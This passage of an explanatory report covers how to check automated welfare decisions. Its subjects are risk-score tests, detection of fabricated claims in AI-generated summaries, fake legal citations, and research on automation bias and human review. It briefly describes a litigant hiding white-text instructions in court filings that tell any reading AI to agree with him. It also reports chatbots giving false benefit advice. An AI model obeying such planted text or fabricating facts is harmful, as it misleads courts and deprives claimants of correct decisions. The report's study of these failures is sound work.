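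The agency can begin by asking her whether the entries are true. Suppose they include three changes of address in the past year, but she has lived in the same flat for nine years and the agency has confused her with another Dunn. With the address corrected, her score falls from 0.70 to 0.35. This proves that the false entry doubled her score, but not that 0.35 is right or that the official would have decided differently. If the agency is worried that disclosure will teach dishonest claimants what to hide, it can show her the facts it holds about her without revealing how much each one counts.

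If the entries are all true, the agency can change them one at a time and run the model again.

| Change to Mrs Dunn's entries | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Interview in person instead of by telephone | 0.69 |
| Steady condition instead of a variable one | 0.48 |
| No recent change of bank account | 0.70 |
| No recent change of telephone number | 0.70 |
| No recent change of either | 0.44 |

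The model evidently gives a lot of weight to her variable condition, but this doesn't show whether she was honest. Past claims about such conditions may really have contained more misstatements, or investigators may have been quicker to disbelieve them.

The table also shows how the method can mislead. This model raises the score if the bank account or the telephone number has changed recently, and in her case both have. Changing only one of these entries has no effect, so a tester who changed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Other changes produce people who couldn't exist, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of work behind her, and their scores don't show how the model treats real people.

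A score is supposed to respond to the entries, so a change in it is usually a fault only if some rule forbids it. Singh and Castillo's rule for their prison models, that a sign of rehabilitation can never raise someone's risk, works as a metamorphic relation. If adding such a sign to one prisoner's file raises his score, the model has broken the rule in his case. Changing a characteristic that the law forbids the agency to use should not change the score either, although a model can pass this test and still get much of the same information from a postcode.

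Another check is to compare Mrs Dunn's claim with near-identical ones. If a past claim differed only in the postcode and scored 0.30 instead of her 0.70, the agency has to explain why a postcode should matter so much. The comparison proves that the model scores two similar people very differently, but not which score is better. The outcomes of similar cases can help settle that. If investigators fully examined the 40 claims most like hers and found a misstatement in six, the rate is 15%, and 0.70 looks much too high. However, this brings back the reference class problem, because someone has to decide which claims count as similar.

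The agency can also check whether the training data contained anything like Mrs Dunn's claim. One way is to define a distance between claims, based on how much their entries differ, and measure how far each training claim is from its nearest neighbour. Suppose that distance is less than 2 for 99% of the training claims, but her claim is 5 away from the nearest of them. Then past cases provide little support for her score. The score could still be right by luck, but it is sensible to disregard it and have somebody examine the claim. A short distance is less informative, because two claims can match on every entry and still differ in something nobody recorded.

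### Faults that pass every test

An error can pass all these tests if it is consistent and everyone involved shares it. A benefit program that takes off 60 cents instead of 50 passes the payslip test, and it also passes recalculation if the manual has the same wrong figure. A risk score can be wrong about someone even if her entries are true, her file is typical and the model breaks no rule.

Errors are even harder to find when they result from facts the software doesn't collect. The Pennsylvania website had no question about foster children, who qualify for free school meals regardless of family income, so it wrongly turned away 16 of the test families. Varying the answers to the website's questions would not have revealed this fault. Escher and Banovic could count the affected families only because the census records happened to include foster children.

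## Detecting fabricated and missing content in generated text

Most statements in a generated summary or letter should have a source in the case record or in published law, so the obvious first check is to find that source. For example, anyone with Mrs Dunn's file can look up what she told the interviewer, even though there is no record of what her risk score should have been.

### One claim at a time

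A single sentence can mix true claims with invented ones, so a checker splits the text before judging it. Min and colleagues turned this into a standard procedure called FActScore in 2023, and many later methods adapt it. It has three steps:

1. Split the text into claims that can each be right or wrong on their own.
2. For each claim, find the passage in the sources that bears on it most directly.
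3. Judge whether that passage supports the claim.

Suppose Mrs Dunn's summary says "Walks her dog every morning and walks 300 metres to local shop."

| Claim | Passage in the transcript | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| She has a dog | None | No |
| She walks it every morning | None | No |
| She walks to a local shop | Page seven: she does so on a good day | Only in part |
| The shop is 300 metres away | Page seven: about 300 metres | Yes |

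This method can go wrong in the third row. A hasty checker would mark the claim as supported because page seven mentions walking to a shop. Splitting the text into short claims makes this mistake more likely, since short claims tend to lose their conditions. It helps to ask whether the passage supports the claim as an official deciding her case would understand it.

The checker also has to choose what to compare the text with. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual options as a single reference document or a search of the whole web. You can't find out from a web search how far Mrs Dunn walks. Official guidance is a better source for claims about the rules, but one page may give different instructions to people under 18, people without British citizenship and everybody else. Before checking a letter against the page, someone has to work out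 which conditions apply to the person the letter is about.

### Three questions for a citation

In November 2025 a British court set out a stricter check for references to legal authorities. The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) concerns lawyers who had cited cases that nobody could find. ("UK" stands for an appellant whose name the tribunal withheld.) A lawyer who applies for judicial review there must now sign a statement answering yes to three questions about every authority in the application:

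1. Does the authority exist?
2. Can a reader find it with the citation given?
3. Does it support the point for which the lawyer cites it?

References from the two cases before the tribunal show how the answers can differ.

| Reference in the lawyers' documents | Does it exist? | Is it at the citation? | Does it support the point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Horleston*, Court of Appeal, 2007 | The judges found no such case | No, the citation leads to a case about equal pay | It cannot |
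| *Dzineku-Liggison*, High Court, 2020 | Yes, but in the Upper Tribunal | No | No, it did not find the policy unlawful on the ground claimed |
| *Muhandiramge*, High Court, 2010 | A case of that name exists, from 2015 and in the Upper Tribunal | No | No, it has nothing to do with the visa scheme in question |

One judge knew the second reference was wrong because he had decided the real *Dzineku-Liggison* himself. The solicitor in that case argued that his authorities supported his points in some way and merely had the wrong citations. The tribunal rejected this because a wrong citation sends a judge looking for something that isn't there. It also said it made no difference whether a trainee or ChatGPT had inserted the errors.

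Ordinary software can answer the first two questions by searching a public database. For the third, somebody has to read the authority. None requires knowing the right outcome of the case, so an official could answer all three about paragraph 14 in Mrs Dunn's refusal letter without knowing how far she walks. But the new rule doesn't oblige officials to do this, because it applies to the lawyers who sign the tribunal's forms. Fake citations are not rare even among lawyers. A commentary on the legal news site Mondaq counts around fifty reported cases in England and Wales.

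Some tools retrieve documents and then write an answer from them. The British government's chatbot works this way, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), from the same body, reports that more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions in two public pilots. Specialist legal research software can also link its statements to judgments. A working link answers the first two questions, but the linked document may still not support the point. The Upper Tribunal praised specialist legal software when used by trained professionals but gave no error rates for it, and its praise does not replace reading the judgment.

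### Asking again

When the tribunal's judges asked Google's AI search the same question about *Horleston* in slightly different ways, it named different sets of Court of Appeal judges as having heard the case. Every name was plausible because each judge was sitting in that court at the time. But a real case has only one set of judges, so the changing answers suggested fabrication.

Checks by repetition rely on this kind of disagreement. The best-known measure is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), building on work by Kuhn and others. It works as follows:

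1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other, which a second model judges.
3. Calculate the share of answers in each group, p₁, p₂ and so on.
4. Combine the shares:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose someone gives a model Mrs Dunn's transcript and asks ten times how far she can walk on most days. Seven answers say 300 metres, two say that the transcript doesn't contain this information, and one says 200 metres. The semantic entropy is:

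0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.80

The unit is the nat, used with natural logarithms. For ten answers, the value ranges from 0, when all have the same meaning, to about 2.30 nats, when all have different meanings. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the value by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which would be about 0.35 here.

The score shows that the answers disagree, but not which is right. Here the two minority answers are correct, because the interviewer never asked about most days. If the model had generated "300 metres" all ten times, the entropy would have been 0 and the check would have missed the error.

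Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, asked Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, questions about Wikipedia passages, ten times each. For about 12% of its wrong answers, all ten outputs were identical. They then trained models to vary their wording more, hoping that the meaning would also vary when a model was guessing. The usual measure of detection is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 50%. On the Wikipedia questions, training raised the small Llama model from 70.5% to 75.9% at best. The largest gain was for another small model, Qwen2.5 7B, which rose from 73.2% to 83.9% on trivia questions. But ordinary training without the extra variety had already brought that model to 80.3%, so variety accounts for only part of the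 improvement.

An agency that normally runs its model at temperature zero, to get repeatable summaries, has to turn the randomness back on for this check.

In long texts, one fabrication can also lead to another. A model that has just invented the title of a policy note will go on to describe what the note says. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a preprint by a single researcher, compared the first fabrication in a run with those that directly followed it, in long answers by four Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The later ones had semantic entropy 28% to 34% lower, so they looked more trustworthy, and there were nearly four times as many of them. If larger models behave the same way, uncertainty in a draft letter may be clearest at the invented title and much weaker in the false sentences that depend on it.

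### Reading the model's internal state

For every token it processes, a language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. These may contain information about the model's uncertainty that doesn't show in the text. A probe is a small program that tries to extract it. In its simplest form, it calculates:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Developers find w and b by training the probe on text in which someone has marked the fabrications. The probe can then flag words as the model produces them, with almost no extra computation.

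In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates, citations and similar details. The next table shows the share of errors each method caught in text by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024, when the threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of correct items. The stronger probe also slightly adjusts the model itself.

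| Text | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Stronger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 55% | 86% | 95% |

On the long factual answers, the stronger probe had an AUROC of 90%, compared with 71% for semantic entropy. Every method did better on short answers, so a good result on trivia is weak evidence that a method will work on refusal letters.

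A probe needs access to the model's activations, which suppliers of commercial models usually don't share. But an agency could pass a commercial model's letters through an open model with a probe attached. When Obeso and colleagues ran one model's probe on text written by another model, the probe's AUROC typically fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

The probes are meant to detect invented details, but many errors contain none. "Walks 300 metres to local shop" can be wrong even though the distance and the shop are real. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly target false relations between real things, or text that contradicts its source document. They also consider it too unreliable for high-stakes use.

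A broader comparison gives less encouraging results for summaries. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using text from four small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B). On summaries of news articles, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 52% and 56%, hardly better than guessing. The best detector reached between 66% and 70%, depending on the model. The best result for answers based on retrieved documents was 84%.

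One likely reason semantic entropy performed poorly is that two accurate summaries can include different details. If one mentions Mrs Dunn's cooking and the other her shopping, neither follows from the other, so the method counts two meanings.

### A second model as judge

An agency can give the text and its sources to a second language model and ask which of the text's claims the sources support. This automates the three steps of claim-by-claim checking and needs no access to the model that wrote the text. The second model can also make mistakes, so the agency has to know how often it is wrong.

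Obeso and colleagues tested their own judge, Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, a model from 2025. They rewrote passages from Wikipedia, inserted 904 factual errors and asked the judge to find them. It found 729, or 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details they had left unchanged. In a separate test on 50 details from ordinary model answers, it agreed with a human checker 84% of the time. Newer models may do better. Checking details against the right transcript is also easier than having to search the web.

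Having a model judge its own work is the obvious way to save effort. The simplest version asks the model how confident it is, but this was of little use for summaries in the *OpenHalDet* comparison, with an AUROC between 51% and 56%. Using a different model avoids the problem of a model judging its own work, but both models may misread a phrase in the same way. If the judging model has to quote the passage it relied on, an official can at least see that the passage for "Walks 300 metres to local shop" begins with "on a good day".

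Researchers also often use language models as judges to decide which outputs count as errors. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers in *OpenHalDet*, and Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet to label most of the text they trained and tested their probes on. Mistakes by these judges make the measured error rates of every detector in those comparisons less reliable.

### Withholding doubtful text

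An agency can use a warning score to make the software abstain, either by writing "I don't know" or by leaving the claim for an official. Obeso and colleagues tried this on short factual questions. Without the rule, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Abstaining whenever the probe's score was high made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

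That experiment found a threshold by trial and offered no guarantee. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) treats detection as a problem of statistical hypothesis testing, which offers a way to control errors. In a simple version, the rule assumes that a claim is fabricated and releases it only if its score would be surprisingly low for a fabrication:

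1. The agency collects 99 claims that it knows to be fabricated and records the detector's score for each.
2. It arranges the scores from lowest to highest and takes the fifth lowest as the threshold.
3. It releases a new claim only if the claim scores below that threshold, and otherwise abstains.

If a new fabrication comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks when all the scores are sorted. It falls below the threshold only if it ranks among the lowest five, so the chance of releasing it is at most 5%. This limit holds however bad the detector is, but a bad detector makes the software abstain almost all the time.

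The guarantee covers one claim at a time. If a letter contains three fabrications, the chance that at least one goes undetected may be as high as 15%. To keep that chance at 5% for a letter with up to 20 fabrications, the agency could limit the chance of missing each one to 0.25%, but it would then need at least 399 known fabrications to set the threshold. Those examples also have to resemble the new ones. A threshold set using 99 invented court cases, for example, carries no guarantee for invented details about a claimant's walking. Like the coverage of a prediction range, the 5% is an average over many fabrications, so the chance of missing one may be much higher in unusual files.

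### What an alarm is worth

How much an official should trust an alarm depends on how common fabrications are, just as trust in a fraud flag depends on how common fraud is. Suppose a detector catches 70% of fabricated claims and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, roughly what the best probe achieved on long text. The table shows what would happen if an agency ran this detector on 10,000 claims from its letters.

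| | 1% of claims are fabricated | 10% of claims are fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications caught | 70 | 700 |
| Fabrications missed | 30 | 300 |
| False alarms | 990 | 900 |
| Alarms that are correct | 7% | 44% |
| Cleared claims that are fabricated | 0.3% | 3.6% |

At the lower rate, 93 of every 100 alarms are false. As a judge, Claude 4 Sonnet caught more fabrications but also flagged more sound claims, so the result would be similar, with about 5% of its alarms correct. The alarms still save work, since an official who looks up the 1,060 flagged claims will find 70 of the 100 fabrications without checking the other 8,940. But with fourteen false alarms for each real one, the official may well stop looking them up.

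If a letter makes 20 claims and the detector's errors are independent, even an entirely accurate letter has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm. Only about one letter in nine would have no claims flagged. About 6.5% of those letters would still contain a fabrication, compared with 18% of all letters.

Fabrications probably aren't independent, as Chakrabarti's results suggest. If they cluster, fewer letters contain any, but the affected letters contain more. An agency would have to count fabrications in a sample of its own letters to find out, because rates from trivia questions or news summaries don't carry over.

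This problem is much smaller for citations, because a search for a published document rarely raises a false alarm. A search can raise one for a genuine but unpublished document, such as the internal note on Morocco that the Home Office produced late in the Moroccan woman's case. That alarm would still be useful, because the person affected can't look up the document either.

### The Open Data Institute's test

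The largest recent test of generated text about British public services comes from the Open Data Institute, a research organisation in London, and its partners. Majithia and colleagues describe how they did it:

1. They collected 2,781 pages from the government website, gov.uk.
2. A language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, wrote 22,066 questions that members of the public might ask, with an expected answer to each based on the page.
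3. Eleven models answered questions without any examples to follow. Seven of them answered 7,355 questions each, and the four ChatGPT models answered 500.
4. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into claims and judged whether the expected answer supported them.

The score, called F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the expected answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, capped at 1. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. If the expected answer contains 10 facts and a model makes 16 claims, 8 of them supported, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.8, and F1 is about 0.62.

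| Model | Average score | Median score | Extra claims per answer | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 16.6 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 8.4 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 6.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 5.4 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 14.2 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 5.7 | 1.4% |

Each answer loses points for every unsupported claim and missing fact, so an average of 0.81 doesn't mean that 19% of answers were wrong. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored 0.96 or more, so its average of 0.81 means that some of the others were very poor. The models almost never declined to answer, and only Kimi K2 declined clearly more often than the refusal detector's error rate would explain.

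Some of the errors could have cost people money. Llama 3.1 8B produced the false claim that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave someone looking after a child whose parents had died the false information that Guardian's Allowance was only for guardians of a child who has died. Qwen3 32B's answer to a pregnant woman in Scotland included a grant that isn't available there.

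The poor answers reported in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* justify the word "unreliable", but the scores need some caution. A language model wrote the expected answers, and people checked only a sample of 100. The model used as the judge was also one of the models under test, so it may have scored its own answers too highly. It may also have scored the other models' answers too highly. Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 17 more claims per answer than the expected answer. If a typical expected answer contains ten facts, Haiku's median score of 0.92 implies that those ten facts supported about 23 of its 27 claims. Either many of the claims repeated each other or the judge counted too many as supported.

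The Open Data Institute also says that accuracy fell when researchers forced models to be concise. The researchers first showed each model three sample answers. Six models then made fewer claims, and five of those six scored worse, but by only 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points.

The test also did not give the models official pages, so it measures their answers from memory. A benefits agency would normally supply the file, which should prevent many of these errors.

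### What the summary leaves out

Checking a summary claim by claim can't detect omissions, because the checker looks only at claims the summary contains. The other methods also miss them. A probe scores only the words the model wrote, and comparing ten summaries won't reveal that "on a good day" is missing if all ten omit it.

To find an omission, the checker needs a list of what the text should contain. The list has to come from the full case record and the legal test. It is best for the checker to write it before reading the summary, because reading the summary first would influence what they look for. Part of the list for Mrs Dunn might look like this:

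| What the decision depends on | What the transcript contains | What the summary contains |
|---|---|---|
| How far she walks on a good day | About 300 metres | 300 metres, without "on a good day" |
| How often she has good days | Three last week | Nothing |
| How far she walks on other days | Nothing, because nobody asked | Nothing |

The second row is an omission from the summary. The third is a gap in the record itself, which the checker could find only by starting from the legal test. A list based on the transcript alone would have missed this gap, and the summary would have looked more complete than it was. Similarly, in the Open Data Institute's test, Qwen3 32B gave a small charity a tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which the deadline depends on.

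A language model can draw up such a list of questions, but a model that left "on a good day" out of the summary may leave it off the list too. It is safer for an official who knows the benefit rules to write the list. The same questions can be used for every claim for that benefit, although somebody still has to find each claimant's answers in her transcript.

The measured rate of omissions also depends on which facts a summary is checked against. An eleven-page interview may contain 400 separate facts. A half-page summary that includes 30 of them has a recall of 7.5%, but may be excellent if the other 370 don't matter. If the summary is checked against only the 12 facts on which the decision depends and includes 11, its recall is 92%, but the missing fact may still be the reason for the refusal. An official can therefore learn little from the recall rate without a list of the missing facts.

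Another weakness of the recall measure in the Open Data Institute's test is that it counts supported claims without checking which facts they cover. Suppose the expected answer contains four facts and a model states two of them twice in different words. Its four supported claims give a recall of 4 ÷ 4, or 100%, although half the facts are missing. Finding omissions requires checking whether each expected fact appears in the text.

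To make the list for a single case, somebody has to read the whole transcript, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. In Mrs Dunn's case, they would have to read eleven pages to recover four words on page seven.

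## Checking by officials and by the person affected

Agencies usually respond to worries about faulty outputs by promising that an official reviews every case. A review works as a check only if the official could notice a wrong output and stop it from taking effect. For Mrs Dunn's refusal, that requires five things:

1. The official can see the evidence, meaning the transcript as well as the summary.
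2. The official knows what kind of fault to look for, such as a missing condition.
3. The official has time to look.
4. The official may overrule the software.
5. The letter that goes out is the version the official approved.

Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, argues that the phrase "human review" hides such differences. He works in the British public sector but takes his examples from American courts. In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, a litigant without a lawyer hid instructions in tiny white text in court filings, telling any AI that read them to agree with him. The trick failed because the court was not using AI to decide the matter. But an official checking an AI summary of those pages would not have seen the instructions that influenced it.

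*Arbuckle v Tanner* shows why the official must know what to look for. AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had not produced them. Someone who checked only for a proper certificate would have accepted them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber.

Lack of time makes officials less likely to check, according to research that Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, bring together. People rely more on software when several tasks compete for their attention, or when a single output is complicated to verify. They may do so even if they don't much trust it. (Too little work may have a similar effect, because people stop concentrating.)

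England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust grades in 2020, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, points out that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm. Giving officials formal power to overrule the software may not be enough, because they may fear blame if it turns out to have been right.

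The last condition was not met in *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*. A Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found and removed the invented authorities in an AI-generated draft, but the court received the uncorrected draft.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. Researchers first identified it in cockpit crews, and a 2012 review of 74 papers found it across many fields. The first experiments in public administration did not find it.

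Kazim and Tomlinson describe three such experiments, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran in the Netherlands between February 2020 and February 2021 with 2,854 participants in total. Participants acted as school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. For each teacher, they had a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a number predicting the teacher's future performance. One group believed an algorithm had produced the number, and the other believed a person had.

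In the first study, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert. In the second, the teacher with the lowest number had a Moroccan name for some participants, while others saw only Dutch names. Participants were more likely to act on the low number when the teacher had the Moroccan name, whether the number came from an algorithm or a human expert. In the third, civil servants followed the algorithm less than the human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to a recent, widely reported Dutch scandal in which the tax authorities had flagged benefit applicants using an algorithm that took account of nationality.

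These results are less reassuring than they look, because the experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in a human adviser. A participant who followed both without thinking would show no difference. A separate experiment with Dutch police officers, *‘Just like I thought’*, found that they followed a mock predictive policing system when it agreed with their intuition. Explaining its recommendations did not affect their trust in it. If officials behave the same way, those who already doubt people with variable conditions are the least likely to question Mrs Dunn's score of 0.70.

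More direct evidence comes from *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that deliberately gave people some wrong advice. The participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits, including food aid. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the food aid rules. For every question, 94 of them saw a suggestion presented as a chatbot's, and the other 31 saw none. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could set their accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

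The table covers the 35 questions that had a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers, and shows how often caseworkers answered correctly.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer without help. The caseworkers also couldn't tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between how accurate they thought a chatbot was and how accurate it was came out at 0.04, practically zero, and they followed inaccurate chatbots about as often as accurate ones.

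The suggestions still helped on average, raising accuracy over the whole test from 49% to 70%. On the table's figures, a chatbot would raise overall accuracy on the 35 questions if it were right more than about 36% of the time, but on the easy questions it would have to be right more than about 81% of the time. An agency that gives officials a mediocre tool may therefore lose accuracy on the routine questions they already answer well.

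The caseworkers advise applicants and don't decide claims. The researchers also asked them not to look anything up, so the test measured whether they could recognise a wrong answer from memory. An official who could consult the rules might do better. Experience alone may not help much. In a 2023 study cited by the EDPS, wrong AI suggestions made 27 radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, regardless of their experience. Training may help more. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found people at the US Military Academy less prone to automation bias than the general public, although the two groups differ in many ways besides training.

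### Green's objection to oversight rules

If officials often miss errors, a law that requires their oversight may do harm. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues this after examining 41 policy documents, including 23 laws or bills. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many policies let a public body use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees its individual outputs.
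2. They assume that this person can notice errors and correct them.
3. Most research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
4. So the condition gives little protection.
5. Meeting the condition still makes the algorithm look safe. This reduces scrutiny of the algorithm itself and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for its errors onto junior officials.
6. So oversight rules can legitimise a faulty tool without correcting it.

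The best evidence against step 3 comes from real decisions about children in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. Starting in August 2016, a model gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. Workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the highest-risk cases. The county later discovered that a fault in the system had turned some facts about families into zeros, so workers had seen wrong scores.

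*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the model should have produced. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Had they simply followed the score, they would have treated both groups alike. Investigators then accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the second.

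Workers corrected errors in the other direction less well. When the system wrongly told them they needed approval not to investigate, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all reports with that message. Many families therefore probably faced an investigation partly because of a wrong score. The figures also don't show that workers noticed the fault. They may have given the score little weight because the call itself was alarming. The screen showed only the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if the screen had also shown the facts behind the score.

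They credit the good results to conditions that many reviews lack. The workers could still hear the call and read the county's full records, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the county started using the model. Nobody knows whether people hired later, who had always worked with a score, would do as well.

Step 3 is therefore too sweeping if it means that officials can never oversee software, but it is a sensible assumption about any untested review. Green could accept the Allegheny results without giving up his conclusion. He would let an agency use an algorithm, but only if it first justified the tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and got public approval. The county's data are the kind of evidence he asks for, though they became available only after the model had been in use for over a year.

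Another reply is that weak oversight may be better than none. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when staff played some part. Even so, 44% of the findings involving staff were wrong, and an agency that had promised "human review" could have kept that promise in all of those cases.

### Time saved and evidence unread

Agencies often buy these tools to save time, but careful review takes time. Reading less of the evidence weakens the review, because the official misses anything that appears only in the unread pages. Suppose an official needs 25 minutes to read Mrs Dunn's transcript and two to read the summary. Reading only the summary saves 23 minutes, but the official then cannot notice that it leaves out "on a good day".

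A trial in Colorado suggests that checking a tool's drafts can use up the time the tool saves. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claims. Eight adjudicators worked on old claims, with the tool one week and without it the next. The tool reduced the average drafting time by four seconds, which could easily be chance, and colleagues who compared the drafts without knowing which had been written with its help showed no clear preference. The tool sped up simple cases, but in complex ones the adjudicators used the time they had gained for editing.

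Hopkins describes the same problem in general terms, saying that if a tool saves ten minutes of drafting but an experienced colleague spends fifteen checking the result, the work has moved to someone else. The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* also warns that public workers with little control over new tools can end up with more work.

However, a faster review can be as good as a slower one. A summary with a link to page seven can take the official straight to the relevant words, and five minutes reading them may be more useful than 25 minutes skimming the whole transcript. This works only if the links cover everything relevant, because an official who relies on them will miss any page without one. Officials may also save time on typing or formatting rather than on checking the evidence. In Nevada, the referee has already heard the appeal before the draft ruling arrives, so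 a ten-minute review doesn't necessarily mean the referee missed the testimony, although it leaves little time for the documents.

A backlog also changes the comparison. If officials would otherwise have skimmed Mrs Dunn's file in five minutes, a good summary could leave them better informed. The agency would have to find out how officials read files before it introduced the tool, because comparing the tool with an imaginary official who reads everything would make the tool look worse than it is.

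### What only the claimant knows

Mrs Dunn knows how far she walks on her bad days, which even the most careful official could not learn from her file. She also knows that she has no dog and has lived in the same flat for nine years. In the Canadian case, Kémy Adé could have seen in a few seconds that she had never assembled a control circuit.

The affected person can catch these errors only if the agency shows her what it relied on. Mrs Dunn would need the following:

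| What the agency shows her | What she could notice |
|---|---|
| The facts behind her risk score | The three changes of address belong to another Dunn |
| The interview recording and transcript | She said "30 metres", and the transcript has "300" |
| The summary | "On a good day" is missing |
| The legal test | Nobody asked how far she walks on most days |
| The reasons, with the text of paragraph 14 | The paragraph doesn't support the refusal |

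The agency can easily forget to tell her the legal test. If it sent her only the summary and asked whether that was accurate, she might read "Walks 300 metres to local shop", remember walking there last week and say yes. She can't see that the sentence harms her claim unless she knows that the benefit depends on what she can do on most days. She also needs all this before the decision, while the file is still easy to correct.

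The person affected has an interest in the result, so she is less likely to report a mistake that helps her. Her memory may also be wrong, so the agency still has to assess what she tells it. She can correct the facts behind a risk score, but she can't tell whether the model gave them the right weight.

A decision can be wrong even if the person affected doesn't object to it. Any objections people made had not overturned the 470,000 Robodebt debts that the Australian government later promised to repay.

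Some people may not object because they never learn that software was involved, or what it recorded about them. Others may no longer have the payslips they need, as with Robodebt, or may miss a short deadline, as in Michigan. The families whom Pennsylvania's website turned away had no refusal to appeal. The Robodebt total doesn't show how many people gave up for lack of evidence and how many assumed that the government was right.

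Successful appeals are a poor measure of errors because some people who are wrongly refused don't appeal, and some who do appeal lose. According to a figure cited by Magesh and colleagues, 44% of American food aid refusals are incorrect, or 440 in every 1,000. If one in ten of those 440 people appealed and three-quarters of the appeals succeeded, an agency that counted only successful appeals would find 33 errors and report an error rate of 3.3%.

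### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Hopkins would first want to know whether reviewers catch realistic faults under the conditions in which they work. An agency can find out by planting some:

1. It copies finished cases that somebody has already checked thoroughly.
2. It puts a known fault into some of the outputs. It might add a dog to one summary and delete "on a good day" from another. It leaves the rest as they are.
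3. It mixes the copies into the officials' ordinary work without marking them.
4. It counts how many of the planted faults officials catch, and how many sound outputs they wrongly change.
5. It blocks any letter from a copied case, so that no claimant receives one.

The test includes sound outputs because an official who distrusted everything would catch every fault. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers who received only correct suggestions still got 35% of the hard questions wrong, so they must have rejected many correct suggestions.

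The results can also give a rough estimate of how many real faults officials miss. Suppose officials catch 30 of 50 planted faults, or 60%, and find 30 real ones in the same month. If they catch real faults at the same rate, there were about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 real faults, and they missed about 20. With only 50 planted faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, so officials could have missed between about 11 and 35 real faults.

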